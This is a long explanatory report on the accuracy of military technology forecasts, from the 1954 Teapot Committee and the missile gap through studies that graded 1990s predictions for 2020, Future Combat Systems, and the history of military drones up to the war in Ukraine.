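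Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official, asked von Neumann in autumn 1953 to lead a review of long-range missiles. The Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, code-named the Teapot Committee, reported on 10 February 1954. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964), the committee expected a first operational capability within five to six years, provided the programme got enough money, priority and good management, and the Air Force relaxed its performance requirements. The committee wanted to loosen the required CEP from 1,500 feet to two or three nautical miles.

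The committee's forecast of five to six years meant a date between February 1959 and February 1960, and the Air Force declared Atlas operational in September 1959. The warhead forecast was just as accurate, although the committee reported before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb light enough for a missile. Atlas carried a bomb that weighed about 1,700 pounds and had a yield of roughly 1.4 megatons.

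The committee was not neutral, because Gardner already favoured the missile and chose members he hoped would sway sceptical officers. Two of them, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, ran the company that the Air Force later hired to help manage the programme. The forecast was also partly self-fulfilling, since the Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority that May, though money alone could not have guaranteed the date. The forecast is much easier to score than Bush's "many years" because the committee stated its conditions and the government met them.

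The forecast covered the missile's timing and performance, not its military value. The first Atlas missiles stood in the open, where a nearby explosion could wreck them, and crews had to load liquid oxygen shortly before launch. The Air Force retired the Atlas in 1965, when it had missiles that could launch faster and better survive an attack.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, the R-7, in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Critics of President Eisenhower began to warn of a "missile gap".

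The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. In July 1955 American attachés watched 28 new Bison bombers fly over Moscow. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and the official forecast soon reached 500. Economists at the CIA then noticed that the Bisons' tail numbers ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34. The factory was evidently building them in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. After Sputnik, analysts dropped the bomber forecast but applied the same figure of 500 to missiles.

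By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record what each had predicted, and Bird and Bird give the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Soviet missiles on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
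| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The agencies' estimates matched their interests. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. Officers at Strategic Air Command, its bomber and missile arm, claimed that the Russians were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so low figures suited them, and many at the CIA discounted their estimates for that reason. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile. Symington had been Secretary of the Air Force and was preparing to run for president. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm by boasting that his country was mass-producing missiles.

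Self-interest does not explain why every agency's forecast was too high. The Army and Navy had reason to guess low, yet their forecast for 1961 was twelve times the actual number of Soviet missiles. The CIA was not buying missiles, and its forecast was nearly forty times the actual number. Analysts saw the Soviet Union still testing the R-7 and inferred that it would deploy the missile widely, but Soviet leaders had decided, probably in about 1958, to build only a few and wait for something smaller. Soviet engineers had designed the R-7 for a much heavier load than Atlas carried, which made it an excellent space rocket but an unwieldy weapon.

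There were signs of this at the time. A panel of experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959, but there had been only 25. CIA analysts calculated that deploying 500 missiles on schedule might take up to half a million construction workers, but found no sign of work on that scale. Most agencies replied that American spy planes had not photographed enough of the country. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, Army intelligence objected that throwing out this negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Eisenhower was also sceptical, because he knew what had happened to the bomber forecast, but he could not explain this in public without revealing the spy flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won.

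That August the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by the U-2 spy plane. Over the next year, satellites showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

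Both figures were still above the true count of four, but the agencies now had much better evidence for forecasting the next two years. Each launch site took at least about 18 months to build, so the construction visible in 1961 indicated much of the force that would be ready in 1963. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the majority forecast between 75 and 125 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force forecast about 250. The actual number was 91.

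## The 1990s forecasts of war in 2020, and how they scored

During the 1990s, American officers, analysts and journalists published enough predictions about war in 2020 for researchers to grade dozens of them later. Studies of this kind have given technology forecasts accuracy rates from 14 to 89 percent. The rates vary mainly because the studies defined a correct forecast differently, and none of them measures military value.

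### The revolution in military affairs

In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with guided bombs, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation defeated the Iraqi army in six weeks and lost few troops. Many American defence thinkers concluded that information technology was about to transform warfare, as tanks, carriers and nuclear weapons had in the 1930s and 1940s, and called this the revolution in military affairs. They often cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1997 the National Defense Panel, a group of outside experts, argued that many other military technologies were starting to improve at a similar pace. Some advocates wanted to cut combat units and overseas deployments to pay for research and new weapons.

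*Joint Vision 2020*, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2000, was the official forecast. Its goal was "full spectrum dominance", and it predicted that better information would let American commanders decide and act faster than any enemy. It also warned that friction and confusion would remain part of war. Its accuracy can't be scored because it set so few measurable targets.

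Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, wrote a book in 2000 doubting that a general military revolution was coming. Some advocates claimed that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, a later review of his own predictions, O'Hanlon recalls answering that no electromagnetic radiation gets much further than 100 to 200 metres through water, and that sonar had little room left to improve. Others expected light vehicles travelling at up to 200 kilometres an hour to replace the Abrams tank, but he found nothing in engine or armour trends to support that.

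### Eighty-one statements

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) is the best-known study to grade these predictions. Kott was then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director. They extracted 81 statements about land warfare from five sources: O'Hanlon's book, a think-tank report, a magazine article, papers from an Army project called Army After Next, and *The War in 2020*, a 1991 novel by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters.

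Ten senior Army scientists marked the statements on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They could skip statements outside their own fields, but each statement received at least four marks. Where the marks differed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to the scientists who knew the subject best and to clear published evidence.

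A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had the system at TRL 8, on sale, or in operational use, even as an experiment. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out how many units an army buys and what effect they have, reasoning that these depend on politics and on whether a war breaks out, which should be forecast separately.

The average score was 0.76, with large differences between kinds of technology:

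| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

The 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical ones averaged 0.65. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only 0.4 percent of the time if a half mark counts as a correct forecast, and 3.5 percent of the time if it does not.

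Kott and Perconti also offer two more generous measures. They counted 81 percent of the statements as at least half right, and 89 percent as pointing to a line of research that had made significant progress and was still attracting investment. The second measure is so lenient that even a forecast of electromagnetic guns might have passed, because the US Navy was still paying for its rail gun in 2018.

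In 2025 the NATO Defense College published a restatement, Kott and Perconti's *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* It puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition, and recommends such forecasts to NATO's research managers.

### What the 76 percent leaves out

Some of the 81 statements were easy predictions. One was that computers "will be widely used on the battlefield". Another, from the 1991 novel, was that drones would serve as scouts, which they were already doing in the Gulf War that year. Kott and Perconti did not estimate how many of the statements an uninformed person would have got right, so it is hard to tell how much skill a score of 0.76 represents.

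Some forecasts on the list also contradict each other. Peters and the magazine article expected aircraft to carry lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. Peters also predicted a flying gunship with an electromagnetic gun, and O'Hanlon ruled such guns out. Pairs like these pull the average score towards one half whatever happens, so it does not measure any one forecaster's accuracy.

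Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' hedges. They changed a forecast that a technology might be available by 2020, given enough progress in some field, to a statement that it would be. If an analyst gave each of ten technologies an even chance and five arrived, the odds would match the outcome, but without the hedges the forecasts would score only 0.5. Removing hedges also gives full credit to a cautious guess that comes true.

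Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to check, which is reasonable for a study of accuracy but makes forecasters in general look more precise than they are. They excluded an influential 1992 assessment of the coming military revolution by the analyst Andrew Krepinevich because it had no date, though they call it prescient.

They did not count the technologies that nobody predicted, and call this "a far more profound limitation" than their other problems. Counting them could lower the score substantially. The 81 statements earned about 62 points in total, but if the five sources had also missed 20 technologies that belonged on the list, the score would have been 62 out of 101, or 61 percent.

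### STAR 21 gets a C

A review of an earlier Army study did count the misses. In the late 1980s the Army asked the National Research Council, a body that advises the American government on science, which technologies would matter most to ground warfare. The council answered in *STAR 21* (1992). The study's eight technology groups forecast which technologies would be available within 10 to 15 years, early enough for the Army to have them in service by 2020.

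Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, asked senior Army scientists to judge 104 topics from the study. The overall grade was about a C. The appendix to the review sorts the topics as follows:

| Verdict in 2008 | Entries |
|---|---|
| About right | 28 |
| Progress overestimated | 27 |
| Progress underestimated | 6 |
| Wrong | 23 |
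| Missed entirely | 22 |

These lists have 106 entries in all, and at least one topic appears twice. A third of the predictions were about right if the 22 misses are left out, or about a quarter if they are included. Overestimates outnumbered underestimates by 27 to 6.

*STAR 21* was right that silicon would remain the main material for chips, that networks would spread across the battlefield and that biosensors would improve. It overestimated automatic target recognition and electromagnetic guns. It also forecast, wrongly according to the reviewers, that by 2020 maintenance depots near the front would be able to design and make their own computer chips.

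Lyons and colleagues considered the World Wide Web the most significant omission from *STAR 21*. The report also did not predict the spread of personal computers, wireless communications and cheap hand-held GPS receivers. Its most serious omissions were in information technology, which complicates the finding that this field is easier to forecast. Other studies support that finding. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) examined 100 predictions that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, against 50 percent or less in every other field, including defence.

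The likely explanation is that chips got faster and cheaper at a steady rate, so anyone could predict their performance by extending the trend. The trend did not show what people would do with cheap chips once everyone had them. A study that grades only the predictions forecasters made will count this method's successes but leave out the developments it failed to predict.

The reviewers were sometimes too harsh. They listed information security and information overload as topics *STAR 21* had missed, but its summary volume warned that computers and databases would "become targets in warfare", discussed electronic viruses, and called for displays that would not overwhelm commanders. The reviewers had mostly given each scientist only the sections on his or her own field, and they admit that some supposed misses appeared elsewhere in the study.

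### Neural networks in 1992, 2008 and 2026

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns from examples. Two of the *STAR 21* groups disagreed about its prospects. The computer science group saw no convincing reason to think that resembling a brain would make a network more intelligent, though it noted some "spectacular successes in pattern recognition". It put neural networks among the technologies that civilian research would develop and the Army could adopt. The electronics group thought that, with enough investment in hardware, neural networks "could bring revolutionary changes to military systems", including unmanned vehicles and image processing.

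In 2008 the reviewers sided with the sceptics, writing that neural networks had not taken hold, "at least not in the Army". They listed them among both the overestimated technologies and the wrong predictions. This was a fair description in 2008, but *STAR 21* was forecasting equipment for 2020, so the reviewers judged the prediction twelve years early.

In 2012 a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2020 such networks were the standard method for recognising images and speech. In 2026 every leading AI model is a neural network. The electronics group's forecast about the technology now looks much better than its critics' verdict, but it was less accurate about how the change would come. The group expected rugged special-purpose chips with "little dependence on software", whereas the 2012 network ran on processors designed for video games and needed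 a great deal of software. The computer science group was right that civilians would lead.

Other verdicts from 2008 also look weaker now. *STAR 21* predicted that the Army would be using robots with legs by 2020. The reviewers judged this wrong, but in 2020 the US Air Force began testing four-legged robots as guards at a base in Florida. *STAR 21* also argued that battlefield robots would resemble smart mines more than mechanical soldiers, and would be cheap, specialised, numerous and quickly obsolete. The reviewers rejected this too, though it fits the small attack drones of the war in Ukraine fairly well.

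Some optimistic forecasts have still not come true. The reviewers reported that the Army might have an electromagnetic artillery gun in service by 2025, but it has none.

### O'Hanlon marks his own homework

O'Hanlon's book of 2000 sorted 29 kinds of technology by how fast they would advance over the next twenty years. A moderate advance meant an improvement of between a few percent and a couple of tens of percent. A high advance meant that forces could do a task far better than before, perhaps by 50 to 100 percent. A revolutionary advance would let them do important things that they could not previously attempt. In 2018 he went back over the list and gave himself an A-minus:

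| Forecast in 2000 | Number | Unchanged in 2018 | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 down to moderate, 1 up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 up to high |

He kept 19 of his 29 forecasts, or 66 percent. All eight "high" forecasts were wrong. He had expected too much of chemical and biological sensors, radio and laser communications, nonlethal weapons, radio-frequency weapons and biological weapons, and too little of robotics.

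Rating all 29 technologies "moderate" would have scored better than O'Hanlon's forecasts did. By his own revised ratings, 24 of them advanced moderately, so the uniform rating would have been right 83 percent of the time. But it would have missed computer hardware, computer software and robotics, the only three that O'Hanlon now calls revolutionary. He got two of these right. A percentage that counts every forecast equally doesn't reflect that those two mattered much more to a defence planner than the exact rating of seven minor technologies.

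His A-minus is easier to defend for his main argument, that most military technology would change gradually. Ships still travel at about 30 knots, explosives and jet fuel are much the same, and many weapons that were new in 2018 were already in development in 2000. He made his forecasts by looking at what laboratories were already working on, because large weapons take about two decades to develop.

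The method works less well when several technologies combine. O'Hanlon says he underestimated how far small, cheap computers would improve robots because he studied technologies one at a time. He also failed to foresee how vulnerable those computers would make the weapons that depend on them. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said it could not be confident in the computer security of almost any major American weapon. O'Hanlon thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period, but it was not one of his 29 categories, so it did not lower his score.

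### Why the percentages differ

Forecasts scored much lower in work that the Tauri Group, a consultancy, did for the Pentagon. Its first study, in 2011, checked about 300 technology forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the results. About 38 percent of forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those that looked further ahead did.

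A prediction succeeded if the event happened within a margin of the predicted year equal to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, gives the example of a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000, which succeeds only if the event occurs between 1997 and 2003. An event that comes too early therefore also counts as a failure.

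Whether the drone scouts in Peters's novel count as a correct forecast depends on the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti read the forecast as a claim that such drones would exist by 2020, and the drones did exist by then. The Tauri Group's rule gives a prediction made in 1991 for 2020 a margin of almost nine years, so the drones would have to first appear between about 2011 and 2029. Drones were already scouting in 1991, so the prediction fails under that rule.

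Doing well on the two tests also takes different skills. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend line, were best at predicting when. Kott and Perconti took their statements mainly from experts and asked whether each system would exist by a deadline at least twenty years away. Experts answer that kind of question well, and the distant deadline allowed plenty of time for delays.

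In table form, the main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 29 | The system exists in some developed country by 2020 | 76% |
| O'Hanlon | 20 | The technology advanced at the predicted rate | 66% |
| Lyons and colleagues | About 15 to 30 | Progress was about as predicted | 33%, or 26% counting misses |
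| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | The event came close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The event came close to the predicted year | 14% |

The percentages for O'Hanlon and for Lyons and colleagues are simple counts from their lists, which neither published as an accuracy rate.

The Tauri Group extended its study in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the group's analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found 2,092 specific enough to assess. They could check 1,055 of these against later evidence. Forecasts in general did better than uninformed guesses, and six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess by a statistically significant margin. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion,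 and short-range forecasts did better than longer-range ones. The analysts could not build a model to predict which forecasts would succeed. Nearly half of the assessable forecasts went unchecked, which could bias the results if events that happened left more evidence than events that did not.

In 2018 Mullins, who had worked on the Pentagon studies, led a follow-up on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It covered population, energy and economics as well as technology. In a sample of 423 forecasts, those made more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than those made ten years ahead. The allowance for error may partly explain this, because a 30 percent margin lets a thirty-year forecast be off by nine years either way, but a ten-year forecast by only three.

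Fye and Mullins both found that events were as likely to come sooner than predicted as later, while in *STAR 21* overestimates far outnumbered underestimates. These findings are compatible because timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened, which leaves out weapons that never arrive. Forecasters can therefore show no bias in their dates while still predicting too many events that never happen.

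### Future Combat Systems

In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, set a goal of sending a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. The Army's heavy units could not do this, because an Abrams tank weighs almost 70 tons and usually travels by ship. Future Combat Systems (FCS) was supposed to solve the problem with 18 armoured vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and missile launchers on a shared network. Each armoured vehicle would weigh less than 20 tons so that a C-130, the standard transport aircraft, could carry it.

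A vehicle that light can't carry enough armour to stop a tank shell. The Army expected information to make up for this. The network would show a crew where the enemy was before the enemy saw them, and the crew would destroy the enemy from a distance. If the enemy did fire, a defensive system on the vehicle would shoot down the incoming round. Two of the 81 statements that Kott and Perconti collected, both from the Army After Next project, describe much the same vision. One predicts that a network of sensors and weapons will destroy enemy forces from beyond the range of their weapons. The other predicts a ground vehicle made of light materials, with far more firepower, mobility and speed than those of the 1990s.

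The Army started full development of FCS in May 2003. GAO's auditors found that three-quarters of the technologies it needed were still immature. FCS eventually depended on more than 40 critical technologies, which the Army planned to develop together. If 40 technologies each have an independent 95 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them will is only about 13 percent. The Army could have managed without some of them, but it had designed the vehicles, the weapons and the network to rely on one another.

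By July 2008 the Army had dropped an electrically ignited gun because it needed too much power, although the gun had seemed certain to go into the vehicles. According to Lyons and colleagues, the Army had still not decided exactly how it would use hybrid engines. The armoured vehicles had grown to nearly 30 tons, too heavy for the C-130 to carry as planned. The Army's estimate of the total cost had risen from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion, and independent analysts in the Pentagon put it above $200 billion.

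Meanwhile the Army was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, where its enemies hid among civilians and buried bombs beside roads. O'Hanlon notes that even the best armies still had no sensors that could reliably find enemy infantry at a distance. Soldiers needed armour, so the Pentagon bought thousands of mine-resistant trucks, heavy vehicles built mostly from older technology. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, said he would cancel the FCS vehicles. He objected that their design, which relied on information to compensate for thinner armour, did not reflect the lessons of those wars, and that the programme included no role for the mine-resistant trucks. The Pentagon formally ended FCS that June, after spending about $18 billion.

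The Army tried to save some of the smaller parts. One was a box of guided missiles that soldiers could leave on the ground and fire by remote control. In tests in early 2010, the missiles missed four targets out of six, and the Army cancelled the weapon as well.

Much of the technology that FCS needed existed by 2020, including small drones, ground robots, remote sensors and networks that share a picture of the battlefield. Forecasts about such technologies earned the highest marks from Kott and Perconti's assessors. Forecasts about vehicles and protection did worse, and FCS needed both groups to come true. It also needed information to be a good substitute for armour. That was a judgement about military value, which no readiness level could have settled, and it depended on the enemy fighting in the open.

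Supporters of the programme could fairly reply that it never faced the opponent it was designed for, a conventional army with tanks. Drones in Ukraine have since made armoured columns easy to find, as the Army had hoped its network would. But both sides have drones, so neither can count on seeing the other first.

Two of the least exciting of the 81 statements, both by O'Hanlon, proved correct. He predicted that armies would widely use mine-resistant vehicles and that tanks in 2020 would be no lighter than in the 1990s. The Army had instead planned its future around vehicles weighing less than a third as much as an Abrams.

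## Drones, from neglected aircraft to the war in Ukraine

A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, boat or vehicle steered by a remote operator or an onboard computer. The United States had already been flying robot scouts for about thirty years when the forecasters of the 1990s predicted them. Because hardly anyone doubted that drones could fly, the forecasts worth scoring are about what drones would be good for. Many of these are implied forecasts, which can only be inferred from how many drones a country bought and at what price.

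### Aquila

In 1977 the Pentagon planned to spend about $700 million on drones over the next five years, according to GAO's *Status of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft Programs* (1977). Officials believed drones could fly dangerous or politically sensitive missions more cheaply than piloted aircraft. Most of the money was for two Air Force projects and for Aquila, a small propeller-driven drone for the Army.

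The Army first conceived Aquila as a simple drone that four soldiers could carry and a commander could use to see over the next hill. It then kept adding requirements. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodrigues, 1997), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, lists an autopilot, day and night sensors, a laser to guide artillery shells, and the ability to survive Soviet air defences. To survive, Aquila needed a radio link that an enemy could not jam, but that link degraded the video its operators used to find targets.

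| | Estimate in 1978 | Estimate in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $123 million | $868 million |
| Procurement | $440 million | $1,157 million |
| Number of aircraft | 780 | 376 |
| Procurement cost per aircraft | $0.6 million | $3.1 million |

Between November 1986 and March 1987 the Army tested Aquila at Fort Hood in Texas. To complete a mission, the drone had to take off on time, fly its route, find a target, direct artillery onto it and return safely. It did all of this on 7 of 105 flights. GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) points out that the Army's own standards were low, because a drone that just met the pass mark for each step would have completed at most 24 percent of its missions. For example, if five steps each succeed 75 percent of the time, all five succeed together about 24 percent of the time.

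Even for the 7 successes, the scorers assumed that nobody was shooting at the drone, although an air defence weapon at the test locked onto it fairly consistently. The Pentagon called GAO's criticism unduly harsh and blamed most of the problems on troops who did not yet know how to use the equipment. The Army gave up on Aquila later in 1987. It had overestimated what a drone light enough for four soldiers to carry could do, and in the process went without the simple scout it had first wanted.

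### Israel in 1982

Israel got more from its drones despite expecting less of them. In the 1973 war it had lost about a hundred aircraft, many of them to surface-to-air missiles. In June 1982 Syria had 19 batteries of such missiles in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Small Israeli drones with television cameras watched the batteries, and decoys that looked like attacking aircraft on radar prompted the Syrian crews to switch on their own radars, which showed the Israelis where to aim. Israeli piloted aircraft, missiles and artillery destroyed 17 of the batteries in one afternoon, and over the next few days Israeli fighters shot down about 80 Syrian aircraft with almost no losses.

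The drones destroyed little themselves but made other weapons more effective, much as infantry and artillery did for tanks. They also faced an opponent that had left many of its batteries in the same places for weeks.

The US Navy was impressed enough to buy Pioneer, an Israeli-designed drone, in 1986 without the usual development phase. Rodrigues reports that interference from other shipboard equipment and difficult landings on ships caused many crashes, and that the Navy spent another $50 million bringing Pioneer up to a minimum standard. Pioneer never met all its requirements, but American forces used it in the Gulf War, Somalia and Bosnia. By 1997 it was the only one of eight American drone programmes since 1979 to have entered operational service. GAO's *DOD's Demonstration Approach Has Improved Project Outcomes* (1999) counts at least nine drone programmes that the Pentagon had started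 and cancelled since the Vietnam War, at a cost of $4 billion.

### The Air Force and the Predator

Many accounts blame this record on an Air Force that wanted to protect its pilots' jobs. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, complained in 2008 that the Air Force had refused in 1992 to help pay for "a vehicle without a pilot". Ehrhard (2010) uses declassified documents in *Air Force UAVs* to dispute this view. The Air Force flew thousands of drone missions over South-East Asia. In December 1972, when cloud covered North Vietnam, it relied almost entirely on drones to see what its bombs had hit. Intelligence agencies paid for more than 40 percent of American drone development between 1960 and 2000, mostly in secret, and the Air Force operated the aircraft. Ehrhard may have been inclined to defend the Air Force, since he worked for its chief of staff when the study came out, but bias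 would not easily explain the spending.

He thinks that drones lost out mainly because there was no cheap way to determine their exact position, and because satellites, missiles and fast piloted aircraft could do much of the same work. He also describes a very expensive stealth drone program that the Air Force and the intelligence agencies were winding down in 1992. Its sponsors kept adding requirements until Congress cut off the money, as had happened with Aquila. Gates may have been right about the refusal, but the Air Force may have had good reasons for it.

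The Predator succeeded partly because its developers had modest aims. It was slow and unstealthy, but it could stay over a target 500 nautical miles from its base for more than 20 hours and send back live video by satellite. The Pentagon sent prototypes to the Balkans in 1995 and lost two, one to enemy fire. It committed to buying the aircraft only in 1997, after analysing the results, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. This is close to Rosen's advice to build a few prototypes and order in quantity later.

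By then, a Senate panel was "discouraged" by the slow progress of drones and complained that upgrades to proven piloted aircraft had suffered for almost twenty years, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Robotic Air Force* reports. In October 2001, the Pentagon's own testing office judged the Predator neither operationally effective nor suitable because it was unreliable and had trouble in bad weather. That same month, Predators armed with Hellfire missiles began flying over Afghanistan, where they became one of the most sought-after weapons of the war.

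The testers were right about the faults. But commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq mainly wanted to watch a house or a road for a whole day, which no piloted aircraft could do, and no enemy there had serious air defences. The Air Force was still slow to supply drones. In 2008 Gates, by then Secretary of Defense, said that getting more of them into the war had been "like pulling teeth". By that year the armed forces as a whole had more than 5,000 drones, 25 times as many as in 2001, although most were small scouts.

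### One-third by 2010

In October 2000, a year before the first armed Predator mission, Congress wrote a much bolder forecast into law. The defence authorisation act for 2001 set goals that one-third of American deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, would be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had pressed for the goals after the Kosovo war, in which NATO lost no one to enemy fire. He believed Americans would no longer accept heavy casualties. In 2006 his committee tried to go further. *Senators Love Robots* (2006) reports that its version of the next defence budget would have required the Pentagon, before developing a new manned system, to certify that no unmanned one could do the job.

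In 2010, none of the American military's deep-strike aircraft were unmanned. The Air Force had been testing an unmanned jet, the X-45, and expected to begin full development in 2008, but the Pentagon ended the joint programme with the Navy in 2006. The Navy landed a similar aircraft on a carrier in 2013, then decided it needed an unmanned tanker to refuel its fighters instead.

By a looser standard, the goal could almost be counted as met. In early 2012 the Congressional Research Service calculated that nearly a third of all American military aircraft were drones. But most of these were Ravens, which weigh about two kilograms and are launched by hand. The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, could drop bombs but could not have reached a target behind working air defences.

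The ground goal failed completely. In 2015 the Army had thousands of small bomb-disposal robots but no unmanned combat vehicle in regular service. It had been counting on Future Combat Systems for its robot vehicles. In 2020 FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, wrote that the Army was still "aggressively pursuing" unmanned vehicles and that its researchers had not worked out how to make them drive across an unpredictable battlefield.

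The Air Force now aims to have 500 of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, unmanned jets that will fly alongside fighters, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). If it succeeds, it will have a large force of unmanned combat jets about 22 years after the date Congress chose.

### Why the United States bought Predators

The American drone fleet grew quickly after 2001, but almost all the money went to reusable aircraft that crews on the ground flew by remote control. *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013) describes a fleet for counterinsurgency in uncontested skies. The United States bought few drones cheap enough to lose in a war with a strong opponent.

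In their book *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that beliefs and identities, more than technical capacity, determined which unmanned systems the United States bought, according to the Hoover Institution's summary. They count mines, torpedoes, missiles and satellites as unmanned systems along with drones. One such belief was that technology would bring a military revolution. Its chief promoter was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades and trained many later officials. He wanted long-range sensors and precise missiles that could find and hit a major enemy's forces very quickly.

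The other belief, which grew out of Vietnam, was that the public would not tolerate many American deaths. The two beliefs favoured different purchases, and the first had more influence until 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States fought long wars against enemies without air defences, and those most concerned about casualties won the argument for precise aircraft whose crews were out of danger. The services' identities also mattered. According to Schneider and Macdonald, the Air Force took on drones despite its attachment to pilots, partly because it felt insecure about its status as an independent service. They conclude that the resulting fleet displaced missiles, mines and robust communications for a war against an equally powerful enemy.

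Wes Hutto, reviewing Schneider and Macdonald's *The Hand Behind Unmanned* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, admires the research but finds the causes ambiguous. Schneider and Macdonald credit individual champions who seized their moment, yet in their account a champion makes no progress until there is a war that suits his technology. Hutto asks whether anyone was to blame for the neglect of weapons for a war against an equal, or whether it just resulted from the wars that happened to occur. Rhodes, in another review, objects that the book has too little on what commanders needed. The Predator could stay up far longer than a piloted aircraft, though it was not especially advanced.

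Rhodes's objection is serious, because the Predator's endurance was useful whatever anyone believed about casualties. Ehrhard makes a similar point about Vietnam, where the Air Force would not have sent pilots on many of the missions that drones flew. Beliefs better explain what the United States failed to buy than what it bought, though price was also part of the reason for those failures. The cameras, batteries and chips in today's small drones became cheap only after companies began making them by the hundred million for mobile phones.

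### The dispute of 2022

Between 2019 and 2021, Turkish drones seemed to decide several wars. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which resemble small Predators, and Israeli exploding drones to destroy scores of Armenian tanks and air defence vehicles. It won the war in 44 days, and videos of the strikes spread widely. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 2021 that drones had made Turkey a regional power and would undermine armies built around tanks.

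In the 2022 *International Security* article *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Antonio Calcara and four colleagues tested the claims that drones favour the attacker, let weak countries match strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They see air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. A drone like the TB2 is slow and shows up on radar, so it survives only if the defender is badly equipped or if its owner also has jammers, intelligence and other aircraft to protect it. In the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, they found that drones did well against old or badly run air defences but suffered against better ones.

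The first months of the full-scale war in Ukraine seemed to prove them right. TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles and missile launchers in the opening weeks, while Russian air defence units were disorganised, but had little success once those units were in position. In a November 2022 study, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine had lost about 90 percent of the drones it used between February and July, and that small quadcopters survived about three flights on average.

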